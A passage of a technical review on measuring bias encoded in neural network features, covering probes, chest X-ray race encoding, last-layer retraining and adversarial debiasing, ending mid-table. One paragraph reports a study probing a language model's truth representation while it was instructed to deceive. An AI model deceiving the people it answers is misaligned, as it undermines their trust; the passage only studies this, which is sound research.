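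Wang, Zhao and colleagues also created balanced versions of both collections, in which each label occurred about equally often with men and women.

| | Labels | Labels with random errors | Network outputs | Bias amplification, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
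| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing made the labels almost uninformative about gender, but hardly affected bias amplification. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the networks use unlabelled features. For example, if women appear with children more often than men do, and children often appear in cooking scenes, a network may associate children with cooking. Balancing the numbers of men and women who cook would not remove this link.

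The balanced rows are clearer evidence of bias information within classes, since the labels can explain very little of an accuracy of 63% or 75%. The amplification figures are harder to interpret because one attacker received yes-or-no labels, while the other received the network's raw scores, which also indicate its confidence in each label. Some of the difference may come from this extra detail. That part would still reflect information about gender in the network's output, but not necessarily in its final decisions.

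The method needs little beyond the labels and the network's output, and its results varied little with the choice of attacker. Model leakage on the original COCO images ranged from 68.8% to 71.0% for attackers with one to four layers, and was 68.5% for one trained on a quarter of the data. As with any discriminator, the measured leakage is a lower bound.

Subtracting accuracies can also hide weak bias features. As the Gaussian example showed, these features hardly raise a discriminator's accuracy on skewed data above what the class alone gives.

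*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed a similar problem in language models. Researchers often compare a probe on a model's features with a probe on a simple baseline, such as the identity of each word. Hewitt and colleagues instead measured what the features add once the baseline is known. They found that properties such as part of speech were accessible in deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

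To use the class label as a baseline, one would train one discriminator on the label alone and another on the label and the features, then compare their losses. At μ = 1 and a skew of 0.95, the features reduce the ideal cross-entropy loss from 0.20 to 0.12, which shows that they contain within-class information about the bias. The size of the drop still depends on the skew, because the class leaves little uncertainty to remove when the skew is high. On balanced data, the same features would reduce the loss from 0.69 to 0.36.

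### Klein's comparison of probes

Ayal Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* is the most detailed test of measures like these. Klein uses "target" for the property a probe should detect and "nuisance" for a correlated property that should not affect the probe's result. For a discriminator, the target corresponds to the bias attribute and the nuisance to the class.

| Setting | Target | Nuisance |
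|---|---|---|
| CEBaB, restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food |
| BiasBios, short biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender |
| Amazon-Neg, product reviews | Negative or positive review | Negation words |
| Amazon-1P, product reviews | Negative or positive review | References to the writer, such as "I" or "my" |

Klein took frozen features from seven layers of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained linear probes on them using several methods, including logistic regression and the difference between class means. This gave 70 standard probes per setting and model. Another 35 used a correction that first removed the nuisance directions from the features. Klein trained each probe on 2,000 texts in which target and nuisance agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time (a skew of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9), and repeated the training on three samples of texts.

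The study compares four main measures:

- Decodability is the AUROC for the target on test data with the same correlation as the training data. This is the usual way to judge a probe.
- CONFLICT is the AUROC for the target on texts where target and nuisance disagree, the equivalent of bias-conflicting samples.
- Within-target leakage is how far the AUROC for predicting the nuisance from the probe's score differs from 0.5 when the target is held fixed, averaged over the two values of the target.
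- Counterfactual sensitivity is how much the score changes when an edit to the text changes only the nuisance.

For discriminators, within-target leakage would test whether the score separates horses from deer using only colour images, which measures how much the discriminator relies on the class. To measure encoded bias, one would instead hold the class fixed and predict the colour.

Counterfactual sensitivity is the average change in score that the edits cause, divided by the average difference in score between the two values of the target. A value of 0 means no average change, and a value of 1 means that the edits shift the score as much as a change of target would. CEBaB included edits written by people. For the other settings, a language model made the edits, for example by changing the pronouns and first name in a biography. Two language models checked whether each edit had left the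 target unchanged, and Klein used only the edits that both accepted. The share of edits accepted ranged from 41% on CEBaB to 93% on BiasBios.

After training at a skew of 0.9, probes with nearly the same decodability differed greatly in their sensitivity to the nuisance. On CEBaB with Qwen, sensitivity ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, so rewriting only the comments about food moved the "service" score most of the way to the opposite opinion. On BiasBios, where nearly every probe had an AUROC close to 1, changing the gender shifted the occupation score by 0.09 to 0.42. Decodability did not reliably indicate which probes were less sensitive, since its rank correlation with sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models.

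The skew of the probe's training data was the main cause. For the most accurate Qwen probes on CEBaB, sensitivity was 0.02 to 0.28 after training at a skew of 0.5, 0.15 to 0.54 at 0.7, and 0.46 to 0.89 at 0.9. In the other three settings, it was within 0.08 of zero at a skew of 0.5. The two Amazon settings also support this. Negation words are more common in negative reviews, while references to the writer are about equally common in negative and positive ones. Yet at a skew of 0.9, the typical probe was more sensitive to references to the writer (0.12 to 0.17) than to negation (0.05 to 0.06). A discriminator can therefore learn to rely on a class with no natural connection to the bias attribute if its training data connect the two.

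Balanced training did not fully solve the problem on CEBaB. The edits hardly changed the average score, but they changed individual scores by about 0.25 in either direction, compared with 0.06 for edits that only replaced neutral words with synonyms. Klein found that opinions of food and service lay along similar directions in the features, so a probe for one also responded to the other.

### CONFLICT as a stress test

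CONFLICT, which Klein calls a stress test rather than a measure of validity, resembles the measure proposed by Kurmi and colleagues. CONFLICT uses only texts in which target and nuisance disagree, so a score equal to minus the nuisance would rank the target perfectly. The same problem arises with a discriminator that answers "greyscale" for every horse and "colour" for every deer.

CONFLICT also depends strongly on the probe's training data. For the most accurate Qwen probes on CEBaB, it was 0.84 to 0.90 after training at a skew of 0.5 and 0.44 to 0.69 after training at 0.9. The frozen features and the test reviews were the same, so the difference came from the probes. In another setting, the target was whether an online comment was toxic, and the nuisance was whether it mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. CONFLICT fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.35–0.41 when the probes were trained on correlated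 data. These probes mostly ranked harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that did not mention them, although the features contained enough information to do much better.

CONFLICT was still useful for choosing among probes. For each setting, Klein used development data to select one probe by decodability and another by CONFLICT, then compared their counterfactual sensitivity on test data. The table gives the results at a skew of 0.9, with Qwen first and Gemma second.

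| Setting | Chosen by decodability | Chosen by CONFLICT | Chosen by CONFLICT, with corrected probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| BiasBios | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Amazon-Neg | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Amazon-1P | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

Among the standard probes, choosing by CONFLICT reduced sensitivity wherever it had been substantial and lowered decodability by at most 0.012 on average. When the corrected probes were available, choosing by CONFLICT always selected one. Choosing the probe with the least within-target leakage from those with nearly the best decodability was less reliable and increased sensitivity on Amazon-Neg.

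A probe trained to predict the target is very unlikely to learn the exact opposite of the nuisance, so among such probes a higher CONFLICT usually means less reliance on the nuisance. The same reasoning supports using conflicting accuracy to choose between discriminators trained on the same features. Kurmi and colleagues instead used it to compare different features, in which case a low score may be due to either the features or the discriminator.

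Klein's results cover linear probes on two fairly small language models, and a discriminator for images may behave differently. The edits are also imperfect. Two other language models classified 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as faulty, often because the edits changed the strength of the opinion. On CEBaB and BiasBios, the differences between training skews are much too large for faulty edits to explain easily, but the small values for Amazon-Neg are less certain.

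### A procedure for measuring encoded bias

These results suggest the following steps for measuring how much bias information a set of features contains:

1. Freeze the feature extractor and collect images that it did not train on, labelled with both class and bias attribute.
2. Create training, validation and test sets with equal numbers of every combination of class and attribute. If the attribute is easy to edit, as colour is, include both versions of each image and keep the two versions in the same set.
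3. Train several fresh discriminators, both linear and nonlinear, and select the best on the validation set.
4. On the test set, calculate J and AUROC separately within each class, then average them over the classes and give confidence intervals.
5. Repeat the procedure after shuffling the attribute labels within each class. The results should be close to chance, and if they are not, there is an error in the procedure.
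6. If there are too few conflicting samples for a balanced training set, train on the skewed data, recalibrate the outputs and apply the prior-shift correction. The test set still needs enough conflicting samples in each class.
7. Report the result as a lower bound, together with the types of discriminator used and the number of conflicting samples.

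## Bias that is encoded and bias that is used

A measure of encoded bias shows what the features contain, but the classifier's final layer may not use all of it. Even a perfect measure of encoded colour therefore does not show that colour affects the classifier's decisions.

### One set of features, two classifiers

Suppose there are two classes, horses (mostly in colour) and deer (mostly in greyscale), and the representation has two features. The class feature is 1 for horses and −1 for deer. The colour feature is 1 for colour images and −1 for greyscale ones. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the two features and outputs "horse" if the sum is positive.

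| Image | Type | Features | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour horse | aligned | (1, 1) | 1, horse | 3, horse |
| Greyscale horse | conflicting | (1, −1) | 1, horse | −1, deer |
| Greyscale deer | aligned | (−1, −1) | −1, deer | −3, deer |
| Colour deer | conflicting | (−1, 1) | −1, deer | 1, horse |

A discriminator that uses the colour feature is correct on every image, so its J is 1. The classifier with zero weight on colour is also correct on every image and has no bias, while the classifier with weights (1, 2) misclassifies every conflicting image. Both classifiers receive the same features, so measuring the features alone cannot distinguish them.

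A classifier can ignore colour even if every feature it uses varies with colour. Suppose the network stores the sum and the difference of the two features instead. Adding the stored values gives the class, and subtracting them gives the colour. Changing an image from greyscale to colour raises one value by 2 and lowers the other by 2, so the class score stays the same. In general, if a change of colour moves the features by a vector δ and the final layer has weights w, the class score changes by w·δ. A discriminator can detect colour if δ is large enough, but the classifier's reliance on colour also depends on w.

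The reverse inference is valid, because a classifier that relies on colour must have features that encode it. Encoded bias also limits how much bias the classifier can use. By the result of Madras and colleagues, the gap between the classifier's aligned and conflicting accuracy within a class cannot exceed the total variation distance. The undebiased classifier of Kurmi and colleagues had a gap of 12.45 percentage points, so the average distance was at least about 0.12.

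### A network trained only on colour images

Wang and colleagues tested whether a network encodes colour even when its training data don't associate colour with particular classes. They trained a ten-class classifier on colour images only, so the presence of colour could not help it predict the class. They then trained a linear discriminator on the classifier's features to tell colour images from greyscale ones. The discriminator classified 82% of new images correctly.

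A likely explanation is that colour helps the network recognise objects. A feature that responds to green leaves or blue sky will respond differently to a greyscale copy, even though the network has never had to classify images as colour or greyscale.

The discriminators' accuracy of 78.2% after adversarial training on the skewed data is only slightly below the 82% for a network never trained on skewed data. The comparison is rough, because a correlation between class and colour may have helped some of these discriminators more than others. Still, an accuracy of around 80% is only weak evidence that a classifier has learned to use colour as a shortcut.

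### Chest X-rays and SPLIT

A similar dispute concerns race in medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. They also found that the features of a network trained to detect disease could be used to predict race. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), Glocker, Jones and colleagues quote the conclusion of Gichoya and colleagues that such networks are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

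Glocker and colleagues disputed this inference there and in the published version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023). They used two public collections, CheXpert (127,118 X-rays of 42,884 patients) and MIMIC-CXR (183,207 X-rays of 43,209 patients). Their networks detected 14 conditions, including pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

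They named the disputed test SPLIT, short for "supervised prediction layer information test". It consists of training a new linear discriminator to predict race or sex from a network's frozen features. To find out what a positive result means, they applied the test to four feature extractors. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two on CheXpert.

| Training of the feature extractor | White | Asian | Black |
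|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None, random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network was not trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to use race for diagnosis, but its features predicted race about as well as those of the disease networks. Even a network with random weights preserved some of the signal. For sex, all three trained extractors gave an AUROC above 0.90. A positive result may therefore show only that the images contain the information and that the network's features retain it.

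Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its average AUROC was about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex than that of SPLIT on the disease network, but it detected disease no better than the disease network did. Sex varied mostly along one direction in its features, disease along another and race along two more. As in the example with sums and differences, a network can encode several properties without mixing them in its predictions.

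They concluded that a positive SPLIT result is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network uses an attribute. They compared SPLIT to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, but this overstates its sensitivity. A classifier that uses the attribute must have within-class information about it, but a single discriminator trained on everyone may fail to find that information. In the census data of Parikh and colleagues, for example, SPLIT would have missed information about sex that was detectable only among people with the same occupation level.

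The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease networks used race, but they did not rule it out. Statistical tests linked race to some of the networks' outputs, and the researchers cautioned that weak relationships could be missing from their plots.

Other researchers connect encoding more closely to unfairness. Yang and colleagues write in a results heading that the encoding of attributes "leads to fairness gaps". *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring the correlation between how strongly models encode an attribute and how unfair they are. Such a correlation is better evidence than encoding alone, but another difference between the models could produce it.

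### Retraining the last layer

If a classifier's bias depends on its final layer as well as its features, retraining that layer could remove the bias without changing the features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this retraining is enough. Their method freezes the feature extractor, which leaves the encoded bias unchanged, and fits a new final layer on data in which class and bias attribute are uncorrelated.

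A calculation shows how much can change. Let the colour feature a be exactly 1 or −1, as before, but let the class feature u be normally distributed around 1 for horses and −1 for deer, with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal final layer computes

log-odds of "horse" = 2u + a·log [κ / (1 − κ)]

This is the discriminator's formula with class and colour exchanged, so the accuracies at a skew of 0.95 are the same, 99.3% on aligned images and 31.8% on conflicting ones. Retraining on balanced data reduces the weight on colour to 0, and both accuracies become 84.1%. A discriminator can identify the colour perfectly both before and after retraining. Retraining would look harmful on test data with the original skew, where the classifier's overall accuracy falls from 96.0% to 84.1%.

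Holstege and colleagues provide real examples, in which whitening improved worst-group accuracy on two datasets without removing information about the class or the attribute. They also found that whitening could improve the method of Kirichenko and colleagues. They describe last-layer methods as remarkably effective but sometimes insufficient, and note that most need labels for the unwanted attribute. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also discusses the effectiveness of these methods.

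Retraining the last layer cannot restore class information that the feature extractor has lost. If the class feature in the example had a standard deviation of 2, the best accuracy after retraining on balanced data would be 69%. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separates the encoding of unwanted features from the forgetting of useful ones, and finds that both are spread across layers. Earlier layers typically contributed more to encoding, and later layers more to forgetting. A fix confined to one layer may therefore work for some datasets and networks but not others.

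### Removing an attribute from the features

Recent studies have tested whether models use an attribute by removing it and checking whether predictions change. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR, using frozen features from six foundation models (large networks that others reuse for new tasks). They tested 24 patient attributes against ten findings that a radiologist might report. For each combination, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from the attribute, retrained a linear classifier and recorded how far its AUROC for the finding fell.

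| Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The features encoded sex much more strongly than heart failure, but only removing heart failure made a noticeable difference. The strength of the association between attribute and finding, measured by the log odds ratio, best predicted the fall and explained 50.6% of the variation. Among binary attributes, adding the strength of encoding explained only another 0.6 percentage points.

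The last-layer formula suggests why. Changing an image from greyscale to colour changes the log-odds of "horse" by the logarithm of the odds ratio between colour and class, which is 2·log [κ / (1 − κ)], or 5.89 at a skew of 0.95. A final layer trained to minimise its loss gives weight to an attribute because the attribute helps to predict the class, so one that is easy to detect but unrelated to the class gets no weight.

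The method of Kim and colleagues measures only linear use. After the removal, a nonlinear discriminator could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so a nonlinear classifier might have used the remaining information. Retraining also allows the classifier to replace the removed information with correlated features. A small drop therefore shows that a linear classifier can perform nearly as well without the attribute, but it doesn't show whether the original classifier used it.

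Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a case where encoded information did matter. They used LEACE to remove sex, race and age from frozen features of CheXpert images, then trained small nonlinear networks to detect disease. They measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a network labels patients with disease as healthy. This rate was higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. The removal reduced the difference from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with features from BiomedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO, a model for X-rays. It lowered the AUROC for disease detection by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

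The improvement was not uniform. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 or over went from 2.7 points below that of the largest group to 3.5 points above it. The results also come from only three training runs per configuration.

Kim and colleagues had also removed age, together with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, but this did not narrow the differences in AUROC between age groups. The two results are compatible. If a classifier treats youth as evidence of health, it lowers the disease score of every young patient. Lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the ranking within the group, so the group's AUROC stays the same. But with a fixed threshold, the classifier misses more young patients who are ill. These patients are bias-conflicting samples, like the greyscale horses. This may not be the whole explanation, because the studies also differed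 in their datasets and classifiers.

Researchers have also tested which features a language model uses by removing them without retraining the model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under instructions to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then ranked the features twice, once by how closely they matched the probe's weights and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

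Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The features the probe relied on most were therefore mostly, but not entirely, irrelevant to the answers.

Two other studies report a similar gap between what a probe can read from a network and what affects the network's behaviour. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read properties such as nesting depth from networks that process balanced brackets, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on behaviour. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a linear probe could read a property from a language model, but pushing the model's activity along the corresponding direction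 did not control its output.

### Testing the classifier itself

The most direct test of whether a classifier uses the bias is to compare its accuracy on aligned and conflicting samples in a balanced test set. Each CIFAR-10S test photograph appears in both colour and greyscale, so the undebiased classifier's 12.45-point gap means that changing the colour alone changed the predicted class for at least 12.45% of the photographs. The true share may be higher, because photographs classified correctly only in the conflicting version reduce the gap. Counting all the changed predictions avoids this cancellation.

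A general difficulty with greyscale images would not produce such a gap, since half of the aligned images and half of the conflicting ones are greyscale. The gap could still be misleading if losing colour made some classes harder to recognise than others. Measuring the gap for the same network trained on balanced data controls for this.

An unbalanced test set can make a classifier look more biased than it is. On the original CheXpert test set, Glocker and colleagues' disease network wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients with disease as "no finding", compared with 20% of White patients. After the researchers resampled the test set to balance race and control for age and disease frequency, the rate was 20% for both groups, though a difference remained for pleural effusion. Kim and colleagues found that AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, but removing race from the features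 hardly changed these differences. Such gaps may arise because the groups differ in how common the findings are or how they appear on an X-ray.

Changing an attribute while keeping everything else the same gives stronger evidence that a classifier uses it than comparing groups does. Researchers must change the input to the classifier under test, or the features that reach its existing final layer. The input edits in *Decodability Is Not Validity* show what a probe responds to, rather than what the model uses. If an attribute such as gender is hard to edit in an image, researchers can remove it from the features, but they should compare the effect with that of removing random directions of similar size, because any large change to the features may disrupt predictions, whatever information it removes.

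### When encoded bias still matters

A final layer that ignores colour no longer helps once someone replaces it. Suppose another team reuses the features from the horse-and-deer example to distinguish outdoor photographs from indoor ones, and 95% of its outdoor photographs are in colour while 95% of its indoor ones are in greyscale. The new final layer can learn to use the colour feature, although the original classifier gave it no weight. If the features contained no colour information, no new final layer could treat colour and greyscale photographs of the same kind differently.

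This matters most for foundation models, whose developers cannot know every later use. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared the features of one such model across sex and race, then looked for corresponding differences in how well classifiers built on it detected disease. Askari and Golnari also studied reused features, and showed that new classifiers can pick up age information that the foundation models had encoded.

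People may be unable to notice when a classifier starts to use such information, because they may not see the cue in the image themselves. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a linear discriminator on a foundation model's features with three radiologists on 480 chest X-rays, and reports that the model encoded sex, age and race beyond human levels. Kim and colleagues found that removing race from CheXzero, the main model in that study, reduced its AUROC for the findings by only 0.0013, so strong encoding did not imply strong linear use in this case.

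Encoded attributes can also be a privacy problem even if no classifier uses them, because anyone who receives the features can train a discriminator to predict a patient's sex or race. A separate risk is that the features might reveal that a patient was in the training data. On CheXpert, Askari and Golnari found essentially no relation between how strongly a model encoded a patient's attributes and how easily an attacker could tell that the patient's images had been used for training.

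## Why training against a biased discriminator damages class features

Adversarial training is a common way to try to remove encoded bias from features. It trains the feature extractor to make a bias discriminator fail. A discriminator trained on skewed data relies partly on the class, so this training can also weaken features that the classifier needs.

### Following the gradient

Suppose the representation has a class feature m, which is 1 for a typical image from the mostly-colour classes of CIFAR-10S and −1 for one from the mostly-greyscale classes. The features contain no other information about colour, so the discriminator uses the class and sets the log-odds of colour to 2.94m, where 2.94 is the class term at a skew of 0.95. Let p be its predicted probability of colour, and let a be 1 for colour images and 0 for greyscale ones. The gradient of its loss is

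∂L_d/∂m = 2.94(p − a)

For horses that are hard to recognise, with m = 0.2, the discriminator gives a p of 0.643. But 95% of these horses are in colour, so the average gradient is 2.94 × (0.643 − 0.95) = −0.90. The reversal layer flips the sign, so the extractor lowers m towards the value for a deer. The classification loss pushes m up, and the balance depends on λ.

For easily recognised horses, with m = 1, the discriminator predicts colour with a probability of 0.95. This matches the fraction of them that are in colour, so the average gradient is zero, but the individual gradients are not. The reversed gradient lowers m slightly for each colour horse and raises it strongly for each greyscale one. The extractor receives the whole image, so it can learn to make both changes, and the class feature then starts to vary with colour.

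When λ is large, training can favour features that hide the class. The table compares features that identify the class with features that narrow it to two equally likely classes, one mostly in colour and one mostly in greyscale, such as horse and deer. Neither set contains any colour information beyond what the class implies.

| Features | L_c | L_d | Total loss at λ = 1 | Total loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
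| Reveal the class | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Leave horse or deer open | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

When λ is above about 1.4, training favours features that confuse horses with deer, even though there was no bias to remove. Below that value, an ideal extractor in this example would keep the class information. Any damage at a smaller λ must have another cause, such as a discriminator that lags behind the changing features, or features that encode both class and colour.

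Wang and colleagues give an example of a feature that carries information about both the class and the bias. A bank assesses loan applications without regard to gender. An employment history that lists "nurse" suggests that the applicant is a woman, but the bank needs that history to judge the application. Removing everything that hints at gender would remove this information too.

### The cost in accuracy

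Kurmi and colleagues plotted the discriminator's accuracy during adversarial training on CIFAR-10S and found that it fell on both bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. They argue that the fall on aligned images suggests damaged class features, because a discriminator that relies on the class could have stayed accurate on those images if the class features had remained intact. However, accuracy would also fall on both kinds of image if the discriminator could not keep up with the extractor, so the plot alone does not establish that the class features were damaged.

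The classifier's accuracy is more direct evidence. The table gives Kurmi and colleagues' results before and after adversarial training, in percent, with the gap in percentage points. CIFAR-I is a variant of CIFAR-10S in which the two groups are CIFAR and ImageNet pictures instead of colour and greyscale ones. In CelebA, the bias attribute is gender.

| Dataset | Aligned | Conflicting | Mean | Gap |
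|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10S | 94.75 → 86.98 | 82.30 → 86.61 | 88.43 → 86.80 | 12.45 → 0.37 |
| CIFAR-I | 87.94 → 85.52 | 69.39 → 75.74 | 78.67 → 80.63 | 18.55 → 9.78 |
| CelebA, hair colour | 90.58 → 93.40 | 57.35 → 62.75 | 73.97 → 78.08 | 33.23 → 30.65 |
| CelebA, heavy makeup | 92.44 → 92.07 | 31.46 → 33.79 | 61.95 → 62.93 | 60.98 → 58.28 |

On CIFAR-10S, adversarial training almost closed the gap, but aligned accuracy fell by more than conflicting accuracy rose. Some loss on aligned images is expected because the classifier can no longer use colour as a shortcut, but a classifier with intact class features should do better than 87%. Wang and colleagues trained a network only on greyscale images, and it reached 93.0% on colour ones. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10S that had shared features but separate final layers for colour and greyscale images. Adding the two layers' scores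 gave a mean accuracy of 92.0%. Most of the loss was therefore avoidable, and Kurmi and colleagues designed GBA to avoid it.

Mean accuracy rose on the other datasets. On a balanced test set, relying less on the bias attribute raises the mean, and this gain can outweigh damage to the class features. Much of the gap remained on these datasets, especially CelebA, so the training may have been too weak to damage the class features much or remove much of the bias.

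Wang and colleagues had found larger losses on CIFAR-10S, where their ordinary network had a mean accuracy of 88.5%. Adversarial training lowered it to 83.8% when the extractor learned to make the discriminator give colour and greyscale equal probability, and to 84.1% with a form of gradient reversal. They also measured how unevenly each predicted class was split between colour and greyscale test images, where 0 means an even split. This measure rose from 0.074 to 0.101 with the first method and 0.094 with the second, so the predictions depended more on whether an image was in colour.

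In two-dimensional plots of the adversarially trained features, colour and greyscale images overlapped, as intended, but so did images of different classes. The accuracy of new discriminators fell from 99.0% to 78.2%.

Kurmi and colleagues saw mean accuracy rise on CIFAR-I, but Wang and colleagues saw it fall from 79.4% to 74.1% and 73.1% on a similar dataset, their ImageNet variant of CIFAR-10S. On CelebA, Wang and colleagues' mean average precision, a measure of how well the network ranks images for each attribute, fell from 74.7% to 71.9%. For that test, they considered only models whose discriminator had lost at least one percentage point of accuracy, which excluded runs where adversarial training had hardly changed the features. The damage therefore depends on how researchers implement and tune the method as well as on the data.

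Kurmi and colleagues attribute the damage to the discriminator's use of the class, but Wang and colleagues point out that even a network trained only on colour images encodes the difference between colour and greyscale, so features that respond to colour may be useful for recognising objects. Adversarial training on data where class and bias attribute are uncorrelated can help distinguish these explanations, because the discriminator then cannot use the class to predict the bias attribute.

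### The price of full independence

Standard adversarial training aims for features that are independent of the bias attribute. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this goal costs accuracy whenever the class is more common in one group than in the other, however one trains the features. For a yes-or-no class, if the classifier's predictions are independent of the group, then

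error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |r₀ − r₁|

where r₀ and r₁ are the shares of each group that belong to the class. The proof is short. An independent classifier answers "yes" at the same rate q in both groups. Its error rate in a group is at least the distance between q and that group's true share, and the two distances add up to at least |r₀ − r₁|.

If the five mostly-colour classes of CIFAR-10S count as one class, they make up 95% of the colour training images and 5% of the greyscale ones. A classifier whose predictions were independent of colour would predict this merged class equally often for both kinds of image. Its error rates on the two kinds would therefore add up to at least 90%, so it would be wrong at least 45% of the time on data with the training skew. The adversarially trained classifier of Kurmi and colleagues made far fewer errors than that, so its predictions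 on skewed data still depended on colour. This dependence is legitimate, because most of the horse images are in colour and a classifier that recognises horses correctly will therefore predict "horse" more often for colour images than for greyscale ones.

On balanced data the two shares are equal and the bound disappears, but adversarial training uses the skewed data. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) cites this conflict as one reason newly trained classifiers could still recover attributes from adversarially trained features. Kumar and colleagues proved that adversarial training can favour features that still contain the bias, so damaging the class features does not guarantee less bias.

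*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses equalized odds, which only requires predictions to be independent of the bias attribute among samples of the same true class. A perfect classifier always satisfies it because its predictions do not vary within a class.

### The best classifier under a simple model of bias

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) built a debiasing method on this distinction in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*. In their model, a signal S, such as an animal's shape, determines the class label, and the image shows both S and a bias attribute, such as fur colour. In the training data, S also influences the bias attribute because of how people selected the images. When the classifier is used, the bias attribute and the class are independent.

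One example is a camera system that warns drivers of aquaplaning. Photographing cars on flooded public roads is dangerous, so developers take the "aquaplaning" images at a special facility, and the background becomes correlated with the class. Another is skin cancer detection, where dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a lesion they suspect is malignant. The model does not fit a system that predicts absence from work with sex as the bias attribute, because pregnancy creates a real link between sex and absence.

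Reimers and colleagues give the proof for the linear case. With the symbols used here for class and bias attribute, the model is

A = α₁S + α₂N

Y = ζS

N is the part of the bias attribute that has nothing to do with the signal, and α₁ is not zero because the training data are biased. They assume that the image allows the signal to be recovered exactly, so the optimal classifier outputs F* = ζS. Its covariance with the bias attribute is

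Cov(F*, A) = Cov(ζS, α₁S + α₂N) = ζα₁Var(S)

This is zero only if the data are unbiased, the signal never varies or the label does not depend on the signal. The optimal classifier is therefore not independent of the bias attribute. To test independence given the label, one subtracts the part of the covariance that the label explains:

Cov(F*, A) − Cov(F*, Y)Cov(Y, A)/Var(Y) = ζα₁Var(S) − ζα₁Var(S) = 0

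The optimal classifier passes this test.

The same algebra shows how each penalty affects training. Let a classifier output wS + vA, where w is its weight on the signal it needs and v is its reliance on the bias attribute. If v is 0, the output's covariance with A is wα₁Var(S). The data fix α₁, so training can lower the penalty only by shrinking w. When the label is held fixed, the covariance is vα₂²Var(N), which doesn't depend on w, so lowering the penalty means reducing v.

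If α₂ is zero, the conditional penalty is zero for every value of v, so the bias attribute must vary within each class. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, require the same of any debiasing method that learns only from observed data. For example, a data set that mostly shows waterbirds on water must contain at least a few on land. They proved for a wider range of causal structures that if predictions are independent of the bias attributes given the class, they do not change under hypothetical changes to those attributes, provided that researchers have measured all the relevant ones. A classifier that always gives the same answer also satisfies this independence condition, so the penalty has to be combined with an ordinary classification loss.

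### Crosses, squares, cats and dogs

Reimers and colleagues tested the two criteria on 8×8-pixel images of a cross or a square. In the 600 training images, all crosses were green and all squares were violet, while in the test images shape and colour were independent. They trained networks to name the shape and, in a second experiment, the colour. Without debiasing, the networks' accuracy over 100 runs averaged 81.9% for shape and 79.1% for colour. The table shows the accuracy with three penalties, each in one version that requires independence and one that requires independence given the class.

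| Penalty based on | Shape, independence | Shape, given the class | Colour, independence | Colour, given the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3% | 84.0% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
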